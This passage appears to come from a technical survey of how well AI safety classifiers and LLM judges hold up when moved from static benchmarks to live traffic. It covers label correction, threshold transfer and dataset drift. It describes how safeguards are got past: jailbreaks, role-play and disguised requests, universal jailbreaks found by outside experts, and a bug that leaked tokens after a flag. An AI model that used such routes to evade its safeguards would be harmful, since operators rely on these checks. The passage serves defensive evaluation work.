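An error of 0.2 percentage points in the false-positive rate hardly matters when prevalence is 20%, but when it is 0.1%, the prevalence estimate comes out either three times too high or negative. Even a careful evaluator could realistically make an error of this size, because measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 harmless items with human labels.

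Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three human-labelled titles from outside the catalogue for one of its datasets, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. It does this whenever its judge marks less than 3.2% of cases as positive, because 3.2% is the judge's measured false-positive rate. Zero is a possible rate, but an estimate of zero then doesn't mean there were no positive cases.

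A judge with low recall causes a different problem, because its labels can leave the true defect rate uncertain even after correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a production judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in AI agents' conversations. In one batch it marked no defects, and no correction can recover prevalence from that result. If such a judge marks one case in ten, the correction implies a true rate between 29% and 56% under the paper's assumptions. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration.

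Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate, but correct it when the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's disagreement with human reviewers is large enough to look like a real trend. At 0.1% prevalence, the judge's false-positive rate would have to stay below roughly 0.01% to avoid the first condition.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J, a measure of the judge's quality. The correction magnifies errors more when J is small. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance grows as 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. Fiedler also warns against using one calibration for two models, because the judge may detect one model's mistakes more easily. When one judge graded biology answers, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, and correcting both with shared error rates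 led to a confident conclusion in favour of the wrong model. An evaluator using a judge to compare replies from two protected models should therefore have people label some replies from each.

### What prediction-powered inference adds

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct the judge's total directly, without estimating its true- and false-positive rates. The judge labels a large sample, and people label a small random sample of the same traffic. The estimate is

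π = judge's rate on the large sample − average of (judge's label − human label) on the small sample

where a harmful label counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0. If the judge marks 18.8% of the large sample as harmful, and its rate on the small sample is 1.2 points below the human rate, the estimate is 20%. The method doesn't require the judge to have the same error rates as on an older calibration set. But the human labels must come from the traffic in question, so replay alone can't supply them.

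Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. They also analysed a tuned version that gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. Their formulas give the following 95% margins for 100,000 conversations labelled by the judge in the example above and another 2,000 labelled by both the judge and people:

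| Method | 20% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 human labels alone | ±1.75 points | ±0.14 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.84 points | ±0.50 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.77 points | ±0.44 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±0.76 points | ±0.13 points |

At 20% prevalence, using the judge more than halves the uncertainty. At 0.1%, both the standard correction and untuned prediction-powered inference do worse than human labels alone, because the judge's false positives far outnumber the violations and add noise. Tuning avoids most of this harm by giving the judge a weight of only about 0.08, but the improvement over human labels alone is tiny. All the margins in the right-hand column exceed the prevalence. For rare violations, evaluators would gain more from sampling risky conversations for human review at a higher rate, and applying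 the sampling corrections used in audits of live traffic, than from adding judge labels.

### Rescoring a result with different labels

An appendix to *Regime-Conditional Verification* tests how much the choice of labels can affect a result. Sandoval and Topcu's method predicts from a classifier's internal activations when its verdict conflicts with the deployer's policy, and reverses the verdict if an error seems likely. They trained it on labels from their GPT-5-Nano judge. They then measured how often the verdicts matched the judge, and in the appendix how often the same verdicts matched the labels that came with the datasets, which they describe as human. Each cell gives the agreement before and after the method's corrections:

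| Dataset | Classifier | Agreement with policy judge | Agreement with dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 89.2% → 92.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 91.7% → 92.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81.3% → 91.6% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 98.7% → 95.7% |
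| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 90.3% → 93.8% |

All six combinations improved when scored by the judge, but two got worse when scored against the dataset labels. Sandoval and Topcu point out that a classifier that copied the judge perfectly would match the dataset labels only 91.9% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93.0% on WildGuardMix. The method moves most classifiers' agreement with the dataset labels towards those levels, whether they start above or below. This suggests that it makes classifiers agree with the judge, as its designers intended, but whether that makes them safer depends on whether the judge's labels or the dataset's are right.

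Neither reference is neutral. The method was trained on the judge's labels, so scoring with the judge favours the method. WildGuard was trained on most of the WildGuardMix items used in the test, which probably helps explain its 98.7% agreement with that dataset's uncorrected labels. Sandoval and Topcu's policy also differs from the ones Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver learned in training. It treats agreeing to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful.

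### Which comparisons survive label errors

Among the three original classifiers, WildGuard ranks first, Llama-Guard-3 second and Beaver third on both datasets, whichever labels are used. When the corrected versions are included, the order changes, and the original WildGuard ranks fourth of six on WildGuardMix by the judge's labels but first by the dataset's. Rankings seem to depend less on the choice of labels when no system has trained on the labels used to score it, though the comparison of the three original classifiers isn't a clean test of this because of WildGuard's training.

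Label errors can't reverse the ranking of two classifiers if the true difference between them exceeds e / (1 − e), where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This threshold covers the worst case, in which one classifier flags every mislabelled item and the other flags none. It is about 2 percentage points when 2% of the labels are wrong and 18 points when 15% are. A recall gap of 10 points therefore ranks the classifiers correctly with 2% errors. It usually does with 15% errors too, because good classifiers flag few of the harmless items mislabelled as harmful. At either error rate, a difference between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2% is unreliable until reviewers have checked the flagged items.

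Comparisons across datasets are weaker still, because the labelling policy changes along with the examples. In Suleymanov and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which applies a policy supplied in its prompt, was 57% accurate on BeaverTails and 92% accurate on their own set of attacks. They consider the second score unsurprising because the model's prompt was written to match their labelling policy. The 35-point gap can't be attributed to the difficulty of the examples unless someone relabels both sets under one policy.

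## Whether error rates measured on static datasets hold on live traffic

Even with perfect labels, a replay result describes the classifier's errors on the stored examples, and an operator wants to know about its own users' requests. The question of whether a result "holds" on live traffic covers three separate claims:

- Absolute rates transfer if a classifier that catches 90% of attacks in replay also catches about 90% of real ones, and likewise for false positives.
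- Rankings transfer if the better of two classifiers in replay is also the better one live.
- Thresholds transfer if the score that kept false alarms within a chosen limit in replay also does so live.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Two classifiers might both lose half their recall on new attacks but keep the same ranking. A threshold might keep false alarms at 0.1% while recall falls sharply. Or every score might drop by 0.2 on live traffic. The old threshold would no longer work, but with a new one the classifier would separate harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

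The evidence on harmless traffic is better than the evidence on attacks, because operators can count refusals in production without labels.

### A limit on stored chats and the result on Claude.ai

When Sharma and colleagues set thresholds for Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers, their strictest limit allowed refusals to rise by 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Refusals then rose by 0.38 points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The 0.5-point limit was a ceiling rather than a forecast, so its closeness to the live result doesn't show that the static dataset predicted that result. The limits for single-turn WildChat prompts and for OR-Bench were ten times as high, and they weren't forecasts either.

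The live figure is also imprecise, since 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations. If the classifiers added 19 refusals and nothing else changed, the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 30 conversations, or 0.23% to 0.59%. The top of that range is above the 0.5-point limit.

Anthropic's summary for general readers called the rise statistically insignificant although the interval excludes zero, possibly because the company compared two separate refusal rates. If the unguarded model refused 3% of conversations, for example, the difference between two independent samples of 5,000 would have a margin of error of about ±0.7 points. The narrower interval applies only if both systems processed the same conversations and the model's own refusals stayed the same.

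The threshold and the policy affect the live rate far more than this sampling noise does. Sharma and colleagues tuned an early prototype to put stopping attacks ahead of almost everything else, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version with a policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

### False positives by subject

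The same chemical-weapons classifiers gave very different results on harmless questions about chemistry:

| Harmless requests | False positives |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and GPQA contains much harder science questions written by experts. The WildChat figure counts only conversations that the model would have answered but the classifiers blocked. The model itself refused another 3.6%.

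Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry. Larger classifiers generally wrongly flagged fewer of these questions at equal robustness, which supports that explanation.

The live false-positive rate is an average over subjects, weighted by each subject's share of harmless requests. If one harmless request in 100 were as technical as GPQA chemistry, those requests would add 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. On a tutoring service for chemistry students, where they might make up 20% of harmless requests, they would add 5.2 points. An operator of such a service who relied on the 0.38% from Claude.ai would badly underestimate the rate, even though that figure came from live traffic. A false-positive rate measured on one set of requests holds for another only if the two have a similar mix of subjects, whether or not one of them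 is a stored dataset.

### Two classifiers set to 0.1% on WildChat

Cunningham and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they fixed the refusal rate on WildChat first and then reported the rate in production. They built four systems, all with policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| System | Setting on WildChat | Refusals in production | Model it guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
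| Input and output classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% | Claude Opus 4 |
| Final system with a probe | not stated in the main text | 0.050% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Only the first two rows allow a clean comparison between the static and live rates. WildChat overstated the production rate by a factor of 1.4 for the older design and 2.6 for the exchange classifier. Both had the same rate on WildChat, although their production rates differed nearly twofold. An operator with a million production queries a day would have expected 1,000 refusals from either system, but would have seen 730 from the older design and 380 from the exchange classifier.

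Part of the difference may come from factors other than the classifiers. The two systems guarded different models, which may have had different users and certainly produced different replies. Calibration noise could also contribute. If the team had used 10,000 WildChat conversations, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range would be 0.08% to 0.12%.

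The cascade's refusal rate on WildChat could be lower than 0.1%, because the second stage can refuse only exchanges that the first stage flags. The team set the first stage differently, so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. The cascade's production refusal rate of 0.036% is therefore weak evidence of how well WildChat predicts live refusals.

The final system's rate comes from a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which based its decision on a weighted average of its own score and the probe's. Without the system's WildChat rate, nobody can calculate how much its static and live rates differ.

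Refusal rates measured on WildChat were higher than these systems' rates on live traffic. The differences were small in absolute terms, and an overestimate is less of a problem here than an underestimate. Some of WildChat's anonymous users may have wanted to hide what they were asking for, so part of the excess could be correct refusals.

### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not comparable

Cunningham and colleagues describe their final system's 0.05% as substantially lower than the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The improvement may be real, but the two figures differ in too many ways to measure it:

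- The older classifiers looked only for chemical weapons. The newer policy is broader, which should make the newer system flag more.
- The older system guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and the newer one Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the classifiers read different replies and probably different requests.
- The first sample was 5,000 conversations from users on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. The second was a month of production traffic.
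- The 0.38 is a rise in refusals compared with the unguarded model. The 0.05% is the share of queries that the classifier flagged, including any that the model would have refused anyway.

Whether the rates count messages or conversations could matter most. If a "query" is a single message and a typical conversation has eight of them, independent flags on 0.05% of messages would affect 0.4% of conversations (1 − 0.9995⁸ ≈ 0.004), which is as high as the older figure. Flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the share affected would be smaller, but counting by conversation could still remove much of the apparent gain.

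Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073% in production, is a better baseline than the 0.38% figure. The final system reduced refusals by about a third compared with the rebuilt version, but the reduction would appear to be 87% if measured from 0.38%.

### ToxicChat and the move from social media to chatbots

Researchers cannot count missed attacks on live traffic the way they can on a static dataset, so most evidence about recall is indirect. They test a classifier on data from a source it was not trained on and treat the drop in recall as a sign of what might happen in deployment.

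*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a dataset sampled from live traffic. It contains 10,166 prompts that users sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between March 30 and April 12, 2023. Software marked the prompts that were almost certainly harmless as non-toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest. Overall, 7.10% of the prompts were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

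Moderation tools from the social-media era did badly on it. OpenAI's moderation service caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, and Google's Perspective, which scores online comments, caught 2.7% at its recommended threshold. Both were usually right when they flagged something. HateBERT, a model for abusive language, caught 77.3%, but only 6.3% of its flags were correct.

The team then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on *ToxicChat*. They scored the versions by F1, which combines precision and recall:

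F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A version trained on six older datasets scored 42.7 out of 100, and one trained on half of *ToxicChat* scored 72.1 on the other half. Recall on jailbreaks was 5.1% for the first version and 83.5% for the second. Training only on ConvAbuse, an older dataset of abusive conversations with chatbots, gave a score of 51.6, which was higher than training on all six datasets combined.

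Lin and colleagues took this as evidence that people write differently to chatbots than on social media. Toxic prompts to a chatbot are often polite questions or instructions. The 72.1 figure doesn't establish how the model would perform on another chatbot, because both halves of the data came from the same website in the same two weeks.

### Leaving one dataset out

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures how much a classifier gains from this kind of familiarity. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or tool result that the model will read. The harmless prompts include business emails from Enron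 and everyday instructions to chatbots.

The classifiers were linear probes on the activations of open models. Fomin tested them in two ways:

1. In ordinary cross-validation, the script shuffles all the datasets together and divides them into five parts. It trains on four parts, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test.
2. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the script trains on every dataset except one and tests on that one. It repeats this for each dataset, after merging two that use the same password game.

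Both methods keep the test prompts out of training. The difference is that, in cross-validation, the classifier has already trained on thousands of other prompts from the same source. The AUROC was lower without them for every model:

| Model supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
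| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With the Llama model, the probe scored a random harmless prompt above a random malicious one 0.4% of the time in cross-validation and 8.8% of the time on unfamiliar datasets. The 8.4-point drop in performance therefore means that this error was 22 times as frequent.

Part of the drop may come from how the scores are combined. A separately trained probe scores each left-out dataset, and the pooled AUROC compares all the scores on one scale. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the pooled figure falls even when each probe separates harmful from harmless prompts well. Fomin had little choice but to pool the scores, because AUROC can't be calculated on a dataset that is entirely malicious or entirely harmless.

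Accuracy on individual datasets doesn't have this problem. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same source with one that hadn't:

| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, unfamiliar source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
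| qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so small differences mean little. The large gaps are well beyond sampling noise. An evaluator couldn't have predicted them from the cross-validation results, where safeguard and qualifire looked almost equally easy.

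The results also vary widely among datasets of the same type. On plain harmful requests, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the AdvBench set and 42.8% of HarmBench. Its false-positive rate was 0.4% on everyday instructions from the Dolly dataset and 17.4% on Enron emails. The Enron rate may be higher because, with Enron left out, most of the emails in the training data contained attacks.

### Learning the source in place of the harm

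A classifier can score well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a text came from. Suppose the training data consists of harmless office emails from one dataset and malicious role-play prompts from another. A classifier that learned only "role-play is malicious" would correctly classify every new example from both datasets. On live traffic, it would flag a novelist's dialogue and miss an attack inside an email.

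Six of the 18 datasets in Fomin's study contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies one of those eleven also reveals the label. A simple classifier identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with about 5.6% expected from random guessing.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The probe gives each feature a weight. For feature j, Fomin compared its normal weight w with its weight when dataset i was left out, and took the lowest ratio:

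retention of feature j = minimum over i of (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ)

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. A value below 0.5 means more than half its weight comes from a single dataset, and Fomin counts such a feature as a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts with the Llama model and 22 (44%) with Gemma. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and the Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% with stricter and looser ones.

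Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop on unfamiliar datasets. Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered overall accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the signals for "which dataset" and "how harmful" partly overlap, so an engineer can't delete one without affecting the other. The best of the seven remedies Fomin tried improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

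The average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of malicious and harmless prompts, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the gap either.

It is uncertain how much of this drop would appear on live traffic. Fomin says that leaving out a dataset may give an estimate that is too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how closely the datasets resemble production traffic. The estimate is probably too optimistic when similar datasets remain in training. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. A classifier trained on a wide range of real traffic could do better than these probes. An evaluator who replays a public dataset therefore needs to know whether the classifier was trained on that dataset or a similar one.

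### A fall from 91.0% to 33.8% on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten published safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a fall of 57.2 percentage points. The fall is often reported as 85.3% to 33.8%, which understates it because the overall figure includes the new prompts.

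Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two groups have different proportions of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that the public group has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group has 135 and 10. A classifier that lets nearly everything through would do much better on the public group without any change in its ability to detect attacks. The totals also make it possible to work out approximate recall for each group:

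| Classifier | Accuracy, public → new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Errors on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
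| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

Recall fell sharply for the three strongest classifiers. It stayed about the same for LlamaGuard-3-8B, which caught about a fifth of the attacks in both groups even though its accuracy fell by 26 points.

Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how small the gap is, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely. That advice is hard to accept, because a classifier that guessed at random would have no gap, and both of these models were wrong on about a third of harmless prompts.

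The new prompts differ from the public ones in more than novelty. Most disguise a request with professional language; for example, a supposed vendor asks how to access a company's vendor database. Some classifiers may have let such prompts through because their own policies allow them. Young wrote the prompts expecting them to be difficult, and all are single messages in English. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points.

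### Training on the test data

A classifier may also do well on a public dataset because it trained on the same examples. Young suspects this of the classifiers with large gaps but says the results can't prove it. An evaluator could test this by rewording the public prompts without changing what they ask for. If recall fell sharply on the reworded versions, memorised wording would be a likely cause of the gap. If recall stayed about the same, the new prompts were probably just harder than the public ones.

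*GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts it had not encountered. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation.

Because of the overlap, the perfect score is not usable as evidence, but memorisation may not explain the zero. Protectai-v2 detects prompt injections, and the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists largely of plain harmful requests with no injection in them. Such requests seem to fall outside the detector's task. In Fomin's tests it also caught none of the plain harmful requests, though it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt at password extraction. An evaluator should check that a dataset matches the classifier's task before blaming a low score on unfamiliar data.

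### Long conversations and attackers who adapt

Live requests can be harder to classify than stored ones even when their subject and style are familiar. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests worked poorly on long inputs when trained on short ones. Part of the problem is that, if a probe averages its scores over all tokens, a harmful passage counts for less in a longer prompt. A 50-token passage makes up half of a 100-token prompt but only 0.5% of a 10,000-token one.

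Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text instead of the overall average. This largely solved the problem with length, but good results on other kinds of traffic also required more varied training data. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probes.

Stored attacks can't adapt to the classifier being tested, so recall measured on them may not hold on live traffic. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the queries from their red-teaming programme against several versions of their system. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. An improved version did better still, but the team warns that this result may not be representative because the red-teamers had never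 targeted that version.

Even live red-teaming can make a system look more robust than it is, because an attack-success rate measured with one group of attackers may not hold for a group with more skill or time. In the paid programme that tested Anthropic's two-stage cascade, no single jailbreak got the model to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

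Even when a classifier correctly flags a reply, the software around it can fail to block that reply. During the red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the bug. A replay that recorded only the classifier's decisions would have counted those replies as blocked.

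### When rankings transfer

Classifier rankings are more likely than absolute error rates to hold on live traffic, because a harder set of requests usually raises every classifier's error rate. This makes static datasets useful for comparing classifier designs. But the ranking can change if one classifier had an advantage on the static dataset that it doesn't have on live traffic.

Of the three strongest classifiers in Young's evaluation, Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts, followed by WildGuard and then Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B. The order was reversed on the new prompts. Granite's 13-point lead over Qwen3Guard there is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 145 prompts, although Granite also made slightly more errors on harmless ones.

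In Fomin's study, the four models had cross-validation AUROCs between 0.996 and 0.999, which barely distinguished them. The Llama probe was narrowly last, but on unfamiliar datasets it came second, well ahead of both Qwen probes. When every classifier scores near the maximum, an evaluator needs a harder dataset to rank them meaningfully.

The ranking of classifiers can also depend on the kind of attack. In the same study, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, while PromptGuard 2, another Meta classifier, caught 36.7%. On jailbreaks, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% and LlamaGuard 28.9%, even though PromptGuard 2 had the lower false-positive rate. An operator therefore can't apply an overall ranking to live traffic without knowing roughly which attacks its users attempt.

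The false-positive rate at which classifiers are compared also matters. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, more than PromptGuard, but it also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. When Fomin raised the threshold to match PromptGuard's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4% of jailbreaks. Anthropic's production systems refuse less than 0.1% of traffic, so comparing classifiers at a false-positive rate of 5%, or even 0.4%, may favour the wrong design for such systems.

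### When thresholds transfer

A classifier's threshold can fail on new data because it depends on the exact scale of the scores. In *ToxicChat*, Perspective missed 97.3% of toxic prompts at its recommended threshold of 0.7. The threshold did not transfer from online comments to chatbot prompts, but Perspective kept much of its ability to rank prompts by toxicity. Lin and colleagues found that a cutoff of about 0.04 would miss only one of 48 toxic prompts in their trial data, and they used it to mark 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts as non-toxic without labelling them by hand.

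Fomin found a similar spread among attack datasets. The threshold with the best F1 was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. Using 0.5 for every dataset lowered F1 by 17 points on one and by less than one point on others.

To guard against overconfidence, Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds on a validation set of only short prompts, then test them on data that includes long conversations, jailbreaks and random user traffic. The reported errors therefore include some of the added error from applying a threshold to requests unlike those used to choose it.

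An operator that can run a shadow deployment can control refusals more simply, by recording scores on live traffic and setting the threshold so that the classifier flags the chosen share of requests. With a million requests and a target of 0.1%, about 1,000 requests score above the threshold, which is enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 6% of its value. Anthropic's exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic after calibration to 0.1% on WildChat. If refusing 0.1% of live traffic was acceptable, the classifier could have used a lower threshold and would have caught at least as many attacks.

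## How quickly a static dataset falls out of date

A stored dataset that resembles live traffic when an evaluator builds it will resemble that traffic less over time. Replaying the dataset won't reveal this, because its examples and labels stay the same. How long a replay result remains valid depends on what changes and how fast.

### Four kinds of drift

Live traffic can move away from a stored set in four ways:

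- Users send different requests. For example, a chatbot gains a coding tool, and programmers start asking it to look for security holes in their own software.
- Violations become more or less common. After an attack in the news, more people ask how to make the weapon.
- The policy changes. An operator that used to allow betting advice bans it, so requests that were harmless last week are now violations.
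- Attackers change their methods. A new jailbreak spreads through a forum because it gets past the classifier.

If x is a request and y is its correct label, a change in what users send alters p(x), and a change in the prevalence of harmful requests alters p(y). A change of policy alters p(y | x), the correct label for a given request. A new jailbreak alters p(x | y = harmful), the form that harmful requests take.

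Each kind affects different metrics. Take a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, on traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%. Suppose that one of these things happens:

- The new harmless requests are harder, and the false-positive rate doubles.
- Prevalence rises to 0.5%.
- A new rule turns another 100 requests in every 100,000 into violations, and the classifier flags one of them.
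- Half of the violations start to use a new jailbreak, which the classifier catches 10% of the time.

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 1% | 8.3% | 1.09% |
| Harder harmless requests | 90% | 2% | 4.3% | 2.09% |
| Higher prevalence | 90% | 1% | 31.1% | 1.45% |
| New rule | 45.5% | 1% | 8.4% | 1.09% |
| New jailbreak | 50% | 1% | 4.8% | 1.05% |

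Replaying the old set with its old labels would give 90% and 1% in every row. The flag rate nearly doubles when false alarms double, but it hardly changes when the classifier starts missing half of all violations.

### Jailbreaks over ten months

Security researchers encountered this problem earlier in malware detection. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2019) that published scores for Android malware detectors were too high. One reason was that researchers had trained detectors on apps newer than some of the test apps, which is impossible in real use. *TESSERACT* proposed testing a detector only on apps that appeared after its training data.

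In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak detector on prompts in chronological order. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks, plus 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. They trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month and then left it unchanged. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. An evaluator who kept replaying jailbreaks from the start of that period would still have measured a recall of about 99.8% in December, when recall on current jailbreaks was 94.5%.

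The size of this fall is uncertain. When the team repeated the training ten times, the detector's average recall over the whole period varied by about 2 points either way. The dates are also partly artificial, although Piet and colleagues describe the dataset as real user interactions. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared and voted on jailbreak prompts. The team drew ten prompts for each day and added a harmful request to each. Half of the draws favoured the prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

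These 3,000 examples use only 76 different jailbreaks. The measured drift therefore depends heavily on how popular a few dozen prompts were on one website. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team checked them by hand.

Drift can be much faster than this. Piet and colleagues retrained a version of their detector every week and tested it on two kinds of attack absent from the dataset, both of which use software to search for text that breaks a model's safety training. The detector caught 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other. Testing only on jailbreaks that people wrote by hand would not have revealed this weakness.

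The study assumes that labels never change, so it doesn't account for policy changes. It covers new jailbreaks but assumes that attackers don't design them to evade the detector. If attackers do, recall could fall faster.

### New threats that public benchmarks barely register

More recent evidence comes from *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. The paper follows Sangfor's classifier through six updates after the original version went into production on March 30, 2026. Each update began when the company's security team confirmed a threat that the current version had missed. Language models then wrote about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrained the classifier on its earlier data and some of the new examples.

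The company built a test set for each threat, mostly from production traffic. The table gives F1 scores out of 100:

| Threat | Just before its update | Just after | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about national territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
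| Role-play jailbreaks | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Harmful requests in mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The average score on these six sets rose from 58.3 for the original version to 97.9 for the final one. On six public benchmarks, the average rose by only 1.5 points, and no score moved by more than about 3. The paper reasonably treats this stability as a sign that the updates did not harm the classifier's general ability. But an evaluator who replayed only the public benchmarks would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

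A combined score can hide whether a classifier is missing harmful requests or flagging harmless ones. On role-play, the original version caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. On gambling, it caught only 42.6% of harmful requests. Someone who replayed only role-play attacks would have thought the classifier was excellent, because they would not have seen the false positives.

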